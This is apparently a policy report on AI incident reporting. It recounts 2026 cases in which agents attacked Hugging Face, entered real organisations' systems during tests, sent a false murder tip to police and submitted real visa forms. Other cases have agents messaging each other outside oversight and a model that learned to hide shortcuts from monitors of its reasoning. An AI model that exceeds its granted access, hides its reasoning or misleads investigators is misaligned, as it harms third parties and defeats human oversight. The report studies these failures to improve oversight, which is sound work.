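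Compulsory near-miss reports are the most doubtful proposal, because there could be so many. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and in one out of 10,000 the agent tests a limit and stops. That is 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year, from one company. Hospital systems already receive more reports than anyone can study. On the other hand, an inspector could use a developer's logs to check whether the company was reporting honestly. A compromise would be to require totals for each type of near miss and full accounts of only the most instructive ones.

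A safe harbor also works differently once reporting is compulsory. The waiver for pilots rewards them for reporting something they could have kept to themselves. If the law requires a report, a waiver just lowers the penalty, and it encourages candour only if the company has to report early and in full to qualify. Evidence on this point is lacking, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot project is appropriate.

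Most reporting laws, including those for data breaches and medical devices, do not require other companies to change anything. INPO inspects nuclear plants to see whether they have acted on a shared lesson, and no other scheme compared here routinely does this. To do the same, an AI regulator would need similar access to developers, and staff to use it.

### Duties beyond the largest developers

GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this is too narrow. New York's law covers models based on the computing power and money used to train them. An agent's danger depends at least as much on how freely it acts, where an organisation uses it and what tools it has. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power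 a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The law would not cover anyone who did this with a small enough model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cause another difficulty. When a company uses an agent through a developer's own service, the developer can see at least some of what goes wrong. But if an accountancy firm downloads an open model and its agent pays the wrong suppliers, the model's maker never finds out, so a duty on the maker produces no report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole chain, from developers to the organisations that deploy the models. The EU's separate provisions for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, do this in part by requiring a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the supplier and the authorities.

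Requiring every deployer to report would also create burdens. Small agencies struggled even to format reports for Automated Indicator Sharing, and an accountancy firm would be no better equipped to investigate an AI agent. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, along with standards for what a report should contain. Without those standards, a deployer might send a single sentence and a developer a hundred pages about the same failure. Matias and Zhang also warn that models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, have incentives to mislead testers and investigators. A deployer that asks its agent what happened may therefore unknowingly pass on a false account.

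Someone also has to decide which organisation reports. If an agent that uses one company's model and another company's software damages a customer's data, both companies and the customer might report it, or each might leave it to the others. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities for AI incidents among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

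## How are lessons from AI failures shared today?

Governments are still working out who must report AI failures, but organisations already share lessons from them through several voluntary channels, each suited to one kind of contributor.

| Channel | Who contributes | What it holds | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based databases | Volunteers, editors and software that reads the news | Public accounts of harm | Researchers and policymakers |
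| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | The same companies |
| Flaw disclosure | Outside researchers | Weaknesses in a particular model | The developer that gets the report |
| System cards | The developer | Test results and known problems | Other developers, evaluators, customers |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | AI companies and government agencies | Security threats involving AI | Operators of essential services |

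### What each channel collects

The AI Incident Database had more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025. Stanford University's yearly AI Index counted 233 new ones in 2024 and 362 in 2025. NASA's aviation reporting scheme receives 362 reports in a day and a quarter. The AI figure is low partly because most entries begin with a news story, and journalists seldom hear about failures such as an AI agent paying the wrong supplier.

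The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor with thousands of entries. Software finds news stories, summarises them and labels each one an incident or a hazard. One entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), describes three flaws that security researchers found in Google's Gemini products and Google then patched. The automated explanation of the label treats the flaws as already exploited to extract users' data, so readers can mistake a successful repair for an attack. Policymakers can use such entries to see which harms attract attention, but developers would need technical detail that journalists rarely have.

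Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. Only members have access to this information, and outsiders can't see how much the members exchange. The agreement doesn't include organizations that use the models, such as hospitals.

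Outside researchers find flaws by testing models. In 2023 one team discovered how to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, including people's contact details, and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing. curl's security team follows much the same practice, but a flaw in curl affects only curl. Rival AI models learn from similar data by similar methods, so a trick that works on one may work on several, and telling one developer leaves the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it might affect, along with a standard report form and legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Model flaws have no widely used equivalent of the CVE list, so nobody can say how many flaws researchers report or how many developers fix.

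A developer publishes a *system card* with a new model to explain how it tested the model and what problems it found. Journalists couldn't supply most of these results because only the developer has them. But the developer decides what to include, and it may never publish a card for a model that stays inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

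President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, and expects companies to use it to share information about threats such as autonomous malware and flaws in AI models. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA called the AI-ISAC plan a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still deciding how government and industry should share leadership, and hoped that getting this right would keep companies from setting up a rival group, as telecom companies did that May. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA separately invited developers to report control incidents and near misses directly to them.

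### How little comes from deployers

Deployers see how AI models behave with real customers, old software and hurried staff, yet none of these channels relies on their reports. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from deployers, but it mostly contains other people's accounts of what deployers did wrong. Nobody appears to publish what share of AI incident reports comes from deployers. In 2026, developers, testing organisations, victims, outside researchers and journalists revealed the best-known agent incidents. None of the disclosures described below came from a company that had deployed an agent in its ordinary business.

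The closest thing to a deployer's report came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests other organisations' models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a cybersecurity test, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of this happened, and had published the report by 5 August. AISI could give Anthropic and OpenAI evidence about their models that neither company had collected. But AISI's job is to find and publicise dangerous behaviour, which is not a duty of ordinary deployers such as banks.

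Lessons from AI failures reach the companies that deploy AI. On 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for security chiefs whose companies run AI agents. Hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it. But companies that run agents have no comparable way to tell developers what they have learned from them.

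### How long each disclosure took

The incidents of 2026 are a test of how quickly lessons travel when nobody clearly has to share them.

| Event | When it happened | When the responsible organisation noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
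| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Agents acted against real people in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 5 August |
| Anthropic's tests sent 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October |
| An Anthropic model sent police a false tip | July | Late September | 9 October |
| Trajectory Labs' agents targeted Epoch AI's website | October | During the test | 13 November |

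Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest intrusions and six days to publish them. It took more than four months to notice the visa application from May, then about two weeks to tell the public. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure. Hospitals have a similar problem because staff often fail to recognise harm as something to report.

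### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems in July. On 16 July it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not name the agents' owner. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. They told Hugging Face on 21 July, and OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings the same day and added updates a week later.

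One day from connection to disclosure is fast, but OpenAI had missed earlier signs because a lesson did not pass from one team to another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not understand what that team had seen. They repaired the damaged system, and the tests resumed.

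Some of what OpenAI found afterwards would help anyone who tests agents. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the agents' test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent that can't solve a task and won't give up may look for an answer where it shouldn't. AISI also suspected that near-impossible tasks had contributed to its incident, although some of its agents misbehaved even when they could have solved the task properly. OpenAI had good monitoring but had not applied it to these tests. If it had, staff would have received an alert more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face.

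OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had been communicating, and some 700 of them had joined the attack. Because there was so much to read, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

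The team had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more data after the team pointed out gaps in its draft reports. Still, OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected its editing. METR could not de-identify the incident, as NASA can do to protect a pilot, because the whole industry already knew about it.

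### One testing company, four developers

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted staff to begin searching the records of old cybersecurity tests on 23 July and to stop all such tests that day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model attempting a fictional hacking exercise had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

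The testing company Irregular had built these exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the test machines had live internet access, although the models had been told otherwise. The same problem caused incidents in tests that Irregular ran for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, so they all knew within a few days of Anthropic's discovery. Irregular may have first learned of the problem from Anthropic's call on 27 July.

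The public found out more slowly. OpenAI and Meta acknowledged their cases in early August, Meta after a news report. Google confirmed its three cases on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had decided the cases did not need public disclosure. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public log of these incidents, quotes Google's explanation that Gemini did the companies no harm and stopped as soon as it recognised they were real. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google had also contacted the companies.

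That defence is reasonable if disclosure is only for the victims' benefit, but weaker if others are supposed to learn from it, because the same cause can have worse effects elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data.

The staggered announcements also hid the common cause for some time. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that four developers losing control of four models would raise concerns about what models can do, whereas one misconfigured test environment raises concerns about managing suppliers. A shared identifier, such as a CVE number, would have made the link plain. All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could have shared the warning under its agreement, but the published accounts credit Irregular with passing it on.

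### What Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic had searched its cybersecurity tests, but its models were also acting on real websites in other kinds of tests. Hoefer explains that a model meant to complete a practice copy of a US government form submitted the real one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one visa application in May and 19 in August. All 20 were incomplete, and the State Department processed none.

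In July, an Anthropic model taking a test on randomly chosen websites sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, but a detective could still have spent those months on a false lead.

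Nineteen of the visa applications came after Anthropic's 30 July account, in which it urged other AI companies to search their own tests. The lesson Anthropic drew then was about tests that should have had no internet access. The test in the police case used real websites on purpose, so staff may not have seen the connection. Companies learning from these incidents should check every test in which a model can send something to the outside world, not only hacking tests.

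### A joint confession and a training mistake

In October, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and returned to it after Trajectory had moved them to a copy. Both organisations published accounts on 13 November. Trajectory's described a gap in supervision that began when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor agents during a test and report fully afterwards.

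Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each organisation behaved well because it knew the other would publish. Neely compares the two reports to the work of Lloyd's Register, which graded ships for insurers long before governments regulated them, but concedes that two reports are little evidence for the claim. The comparison also falls short because Lloyd's Register sent its own surveyors to inspect ships, whereas Trajectory wrote about itself. The argument about mutual pressure is better, but it applies only when the other party has noticed the incident. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed, so neither would have published anything if Anthropic had kept quiet.

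Google described a mistake that no outsider could have seen. Developers have models write out their reasoning, partly so that monitors can read it and catch cheating. During one training run, Google accidentally penalized this written reasoning when it showed the model taking shortcuts. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but it more often took them without saying so. Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning might have thought the penalty had worked.

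This is close to an ideal shared lesson because it names a specific error that any developer can check for in its own training. It was also fairly easy to share, because nobody outside Google had been harmed. Google disclosed the Gemini intrusions, which did have victims, only after a newspaper asked. Two events at one company can't establish a pattern, but they fit the view that companies share technical lessons more readily than embarrassing ones.

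### Who searched their own records?

Disclosure did prompt others to look. The clearest example is Anthropic, which says it began its first search because of OpenAI's announcement. Staff also learned from the announcement what to look for, which matters when incidents are rare. The three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

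Anthropic later widened the search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all the models Anthropic found had reached the internet in tests built by the same partner. AISI is also checking its past tests for behaviour it may have overlooked.

Potential victims also searched. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then examined its own sites. By Willison's account, it found edits that seem to have begun on 12 May, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Some of the same researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI had not disclosed that attack, so its published accounts did not give outsiders a full list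 of places to look.

Every developer known to have searched for incidents, or to have heard from Irregular, had incidents of its own. No developer appears to have published a search that found none. Such a result would help others judge how common incidents are, but a company gains little attention by announcing that it has nothing to report. Companies that only use AI agents have even less reason to publish such a result.

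### Did anyone change practice?

The organisations that had incidents say they have made substantial changes. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Irregular has changed its testing process, and AISI now requires staff to justify internet access.

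These are mostly cases of organisations learning from their own failures. The best example of other organisations acting on a lesson involves ordinary software. OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory, a program for managing software packages, and OpenAI reported them to its maker, JFrog. Willison notes that the release notes for the corrected version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff. Any company that uses Artifactory can install the update, and a scanner can check whether it has. The lesson about impossible tasks has no equivalent update or scanner. Each company has to find a long report, work out whether it applies to its own tests and decide what to do.

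More organizations are also inviting independent investigators. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those METR had at OpenAI. AISI plans to have METR review its incident too.

Other organisations may have read the reports and changed nothing. In August, AISI warned evaluators about open internet access and weak monitoring during tests. Two months later, Trajectory's agents were on Epoch's live website during a gap in Trajectory's supervision. Trajectory may have known of the warning and misjudged the risk, or it may never have seen the warning.

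Outsiders can't easily check the changes that companies report. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover the company's planned remedies. In its reply to a letter of 10 August, Anthropic did not say whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test systems before 23 July. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked again in a follow-up letter. The answer would help other developers decide whether they need better monitoring or only need to read the logs they already have. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can leave such questions unanswered.

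### Proposals for a common channel

Some of these weaknesses were known before the summer. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended NIST's workshop on managing AI incidents. The resulting report, which NIST published on 2 November, lists monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents among the areas that need more work, and proposes new resources to help developers prepare. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. By the time the report came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI had all dealt with incidents in which monitoring failed or started too late.

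On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries and other parties launch a voluntary pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). He recommended a "practical and flexible approach" to AI governance. There is a good case for a cross-border scheme. AISI, a British agency, ran tests in which American models targeted users of an American platform, and in another event OpenAI's agents left messages on a German wiki. A reporting office in any one country could easily have seen only part of either event.

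The pilot's usefulness will depend on which countries join. Most of the largest AI developers are in the United States and China, so a scheme that included neither would receive reports mainly from deployers and victims. It would miss the developers' internal records, but it could collect the reports that existing channels mostly lack.

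## What would let AI deployment lessons build up across organisations?

If deployers did report their AI failures, whether to Singapore's pilot or to another scheme, the lessons would spread in two ways. A *model lesson* concerns how a model behaves wherever people use it, and the model's developer can fix the problem for every deployer at once. A *use lesson* concerns the arrangements around the model, such as its permissions, who reviews its work, how fast a company rolls it out and what staff learn about it, and each deployer has to adopt it separately. Similarly, British hospitals all got safer plasma when their blood service changed its supply, while preventing falls takes work on each ward.

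Deployers can't always tell whether a failure holds a lesson about the model or about how they used it. They can rewrite the instructions they give a model (the prompt), but they can't retrain it. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tracked a model's errors while software repeatedly revised its prompt, and found that reasoning errors outlasted formatting errors. A deployer facing a reasoning error like that needs the developer's help. In other cases the developer can do little, because many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). One check is to rerun the failed task with a different model, then with the original model under tighter permissions. If each change stops the failure, there are lessons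 about both the model and its use.

### An agent that pays refunds too early

In an invented case, a retailer's policy is to pay refunds only after its warehouse records the return. Its customer-service agent runs on a developer's model inside another company's software, and can pay out up to $200 without approval. When customers say they have posted an item back, the agent takes that as proof and pays. Most customers are honest, but some parcels never arrive and some items were never refundable. After three weeks, a clerk compares refunds with returns and finds 400 wrong payments averaging $60, a loss of $24,000.

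The retailer would probably add a line to the prompt and tell nobody. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published by Australia's industry department, notes that the public hears about dramatic failures, such as a coding agent deleting a live database, but nobody collects the subtler ones that deployers find internally.

A good report would let someone outside the organisation reproduce the failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks for activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, describes a standard form for flaws in AI models that adds the steps to reproduce the problem, the policy it violates and how often it occurs. The retailer could measure how often its problem occurs by running 200 conversations with made-up customers.

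| Part of the report | What it includes | What to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Name and version of each | The retailer's name and its other suppliers |
| Instructions | The refund rule as the prompt worded it | Prices, discount codes, fraud thresholds |
| Tools | The agent could pay $200 unapproved and could not see warehouse records | Passwords, keys, internal addresses |
| Sequence | What the agent read and did in a few typical conversations | Names, order numbers, card details, customers' exact words |
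| Frequency | 12 early refunds in 200 test conversations | Total sales and refunds |
| Discovery | A clerk compared refunds with returns after three weeks | The clerk's name |
| Remedy | With a check of warehouse records before payment, none in 200 | Nothing |

Removing the retailer's name may not hide its identity. If only one large shoe shop uses that software, the software's name and the word "shoes" identify it. An operator that sees many reports is better placed than the retailer to notice this, and could write "a retailer" instead. The remedy also needs a caveat that a result of none in 200 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 percent.

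No single recipient could act on everything in the report:

| Recipient | What it receives | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The full test conversations | Train the model to treat a customer's statement as a claim to check |
| Maker of the customer-service software | The tools and permissions | Require a warehouse record by default before any refund |
| Other deployers | The cause, the remedy and a test | Lower the payment limit, compare refunds with returns daily, start with a few customers |
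| Neutral operator | Everything, including the name until its questions are answered | Look for the same failure in other reports |

The software maker's change may be the most valuable because, like a patch, it gives every customer the benefit of a lesson learned in use, even those who never read a report.

### How large the stock can get

Suppose deployers have 1,000 incidents a year and report 20 percent of them, and analysts turn a quarter of those reports into usable lessons. That adds 50 lessons a year. If S is the existing stock of lessons and a share d of it goes out of date each year, next year's stock is (1 − d)S + 50. The stock stops growing when the number of lessons going out of date, dS, equals the 50 added, which happens when S = 50/d.

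| | 10% go out of date yearly | 50% go out of date yearly |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 50 | 50 |
| After 5 years | 205 | 97 |
| After 10 years | 326 | 100 |
| Long run | 500 | 100 |

If lessons decay quickly, the scheme reaches its ceiling within a few years, and further effort only replaces the lessons it loses. Doubling the number of usable reports or halving the rate of decay doubles either ceiling. Both ceilings count available lessons, whether or not anyone uses them. If 40 percent of them led to a change elsewhere, the long-run figures for lessons in use would be 200 and 40.

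Model lessons and use lessons probably go out of date at different speeds. If arrivals were split evenly, at 25 each, and model lessons decayed at 50 percent while use lessons decayed at 10 percent, the stock would settle at 25/0.5 + 25/0.1 = 300, of which 250 would be use lessons. A small stock of model lessons can still be good news, because the lesson about early refunds is no longer needed once it has led the developer to fix them for everyone.

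So far we have assumed that old lessons don't help produce new ones. If each lesson in stock instead helps analysts produce g more lessons a year, perhaps because they can recognise a familiar failure quickly, the stock settles at 50/(d − g). With g at 5 percent, the slow-decay ceiling doubles from 500 to 1,000, while the fast-decay ceiling rises only from 100 to 111, so reuse adds little unless lessons last.

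### How long lessons last

Nobody seems to have measured what share of lessons goes out of date each year, but several studies offer relevant evidence. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) logged 118 failures by AI agents that maintained one person's files, mostly over six weeks, then replayed five of them on a recent model with and without the original fix. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure did not happen even without the fix, so the lesson was no longer needed. In the fourth, the agent forgot to update a count in the documentation whenever an automatic check was missing, and the check prevented this every time.

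That might suggest decay nearer 50 percent than 10, but the study ran each condition only three times, and a failure that occurs in one run out of five has a 51 percent chance of not appearing in three runs. The study also covered only one user's files. Its more persuasive finding is that outdated documentation, which accounted for 48 of the 118 failures, kept recurring because it came from changes in the files and not from a weakness in the model.

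*Prompt Migration* (2025) gives a much slower rate. A company's search application had prompts that passed every test on one version of GPT-4. The same prompts passed 98 percent of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview. If three upgrades a year each broke 2.5 percent, about 7 percent would fail within a year. But the two studies measured different things. A prompt can keep working long after the model has stopped needing it, so a company that never tests the model without its old rules will overestimate how many still matter.

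Model weaknesses also change unevenly. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes an update that reduced one of an agent's nine failure modes, repeating steps, while the other eight stayed within the normal variation between runs. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that some failures vanished across model generations and others persisted. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) reports that users' complaints about open-source models shifted from crashes towards subtly wrong behaviour as versions improved. Crashes made up 146 of the 245 issues reported for the older Qwen model. A company notices a crash immediately, but the retailer took three weeks to notice the refunds. As models improve, old lessons may stop applying while new ones become harder to detect.

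### Why would the retailer report?

The retailer has little to fear from a regulator, so a waiver like the one that protects pilots would give it little reason to report. The most useful thing it could get in return is help with its own case, which a company that doesn't report would not get. An analyst might reply that two other companies have seen early refunds and that a certain setting stopped them, or a developer might promise an answer within a week to any report it can reproduce. An insurer could also offer a discount to companies that report, but it would first need evidence that reporting reduces claims.

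A neutral operator would help if the retailer doubts its suppliers' motives. A software maker that wants to renew the contract might call the problem a customer error, and a developer might not want its competitors to hear of it. But neutrality alone has not led companies to contribute. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Wei and Heim also describe the pesticide industry, where harm occurs far from the manufacturer, as it does with AI. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments send information to several overlapping systems. This suggests setting up several reporting channels for AI, perhaps one for shops and one for hospitals, with a shared format so that analysts can combine the reports.

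Somebody has to pay those analysts. Two hundred reports at six hours each would occupy less than one full-time person, but 20,000 would need about 70. The larger number is plausible. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's Muse agents quickly reached more than four million users, and if one user in 1,000 had a failure worth reporting each year, that product alone would produce more than 4,000 reports annually. If most reports described the same three failures, paying analysts to answer every reporter would be wasteful, and an automatic reply with the known remedy would do.

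Protection should cover the act of sharing and the retailer's analysis, but it should not limit customers' claims. Those claims would matter if the agent had refused valid refunds instead of paying invalid ones.

The hardest condition to meet is making it noticeable when an organisation fails to report an incident. An outsider can't see wrong refunds in another company's accounts, and inspecting thousands of deployers the way nuclear operators inspect one another would cost far too much. But a few large developers and software makers could feasibly state each year how many records they searched and what they found, even if they found nothing, and an auditor could check a sample.

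### Lessons that other organisations can run

The operator could share its lesson about refunds as an automated test, which, unlike a written warning, doesn't depend on someone reading it. The test would simulate a shop with some customers whose returned parcels have arrived and some who only say they have posted them. An agent would pass if it refunded the first group and made the second wait. The test needs the valid refunds because otherwise an agent that refused everyone would pass. Any deployer could run it before an upgrade, and the results would also show when the lesson was no longer needed.

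Tests like these would fill a gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared a public catalogue of agent failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. The test cases covered three of the catalogue's 12 types of system, and in every case an attacker triggered the failure. Yet 92 of the catalogue's 487 records describe failures that no attacker provoked, and 87 of those did real harm. The early refunds would also count as failures without an attacker.

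Kumar and colleagues also show how common identifiers can help. They merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source. Each remaining record has a permanent number and the same fields, with unknown facts marked as unknown. But the catalogue draws on public disclosures, so it leaves out retailers that disclose nothing.

A developer can game shared tests by training a model on the published examples until it passes without learning the general point. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises this doubt about the alignment benchmarks that AI companies already report. To detect this, the operator could publish half of its test conversations, keep the rest secret and compare scores on the two halves.

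Most of the case for these conditions comes from other industries:

| Condition | Evidence elsewhere | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private return | Aviation's waiver and nuclear insurance discounts, neither tested alone | None for deployers |
| Neutral operator | Strong growth when NASA took over aviation reports, weak uptake in rail | None, so this is an analogy |
| Analysts who reply | More reports in Australian hospital units, from a package of changes | None, so this is an analogy |
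| Identifiers and formats | CVE numbers let software match flaws to products | The registry's merged duplicates, but no effect on failures |
| Bounded protection | Mixed, because silence continued under strong laws | None, so this is an analogy |
| Visible silence | Nuclear inspections worked, public refusal cost railroads little | None for deployers |
| Reusable outputs | Software patches | Direct but small: tests caught failures in two single-organisation studies |

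### What the retailer may not be free to share

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to sharing lessons about how a model is used than lessons about the model itself. A company gives little away by telling rivals that a refund requires a warehouse record. But a developer that explains why its model accepted customers' claims may have to describe its training data, which competitors want to know about.

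Attackers could use the refund report immediately by telling every shop with the same software that a parcel is in the post. Coordinated disclosure would suit this case. The developer and software maker would receive the test first, and other deployers would receive it once a default setting blocks the payment. Longpre and Appel warn that early publication is riskier for flaws that several models share. But during the delay, deployers who could have lowered a payment limit that afternoon would keep losing money.

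The operator's records of failures, like Gold Eagle's list of unpatched flaws, would attract thieves. METR, which holds sensitive findings from several AI companies, has disclosed two security incidents (METR, 2026). In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through its account, and in May others probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive and treats both incidents as near misses. A scheme for sharing AI lessons would need a security budget from the start, and could reduce the risk by deleting details once a fix is out.

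Customers' confidentiality is easier to protect if the operator shares test cases, because the customers in them are invented. Contracts are harder to deal with. Longpre and Appel say that developers' terms can deter people from looking for flaws by prohibiting "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a cautious lawyer might think that these terms cover 200 scripted conversations. The software maker's contract may also forbid customers to discuss its product's faults. Since a few suppliers write the contracts for thousands of deployers, a standard clause allowing reports to a named operator could remove much of this obstacle with little effort.

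### Could evaluators inside the laboratories do the job?

After the summer's incidents, AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. METR had earlier reviewed an Anthropic risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In October, Anthropic gave METR staff access that it described as employee-like in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

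The loss of the veto did not make the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The older review had relied only on a written report, so there was less to redact. METR was free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

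On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are public in some detail. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

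| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models subvert their developer's controls | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
| OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limit | Nothing learned from staff conversations without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
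| Evaluator may disclose | How redactions affect its conclusions | The same |

Evaluators working under these terms would make poor neutral operators of a sharing scheme. Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep useful information from its rivals, but a sharing scheme would have to inform those same companies. The rule on staff conversations is nearly the opposite of NASA's practice with pilots. Transluce could not publish results about an internal model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Removing identifying details would also do almost nothing to hide which company was involved, because there are so few.

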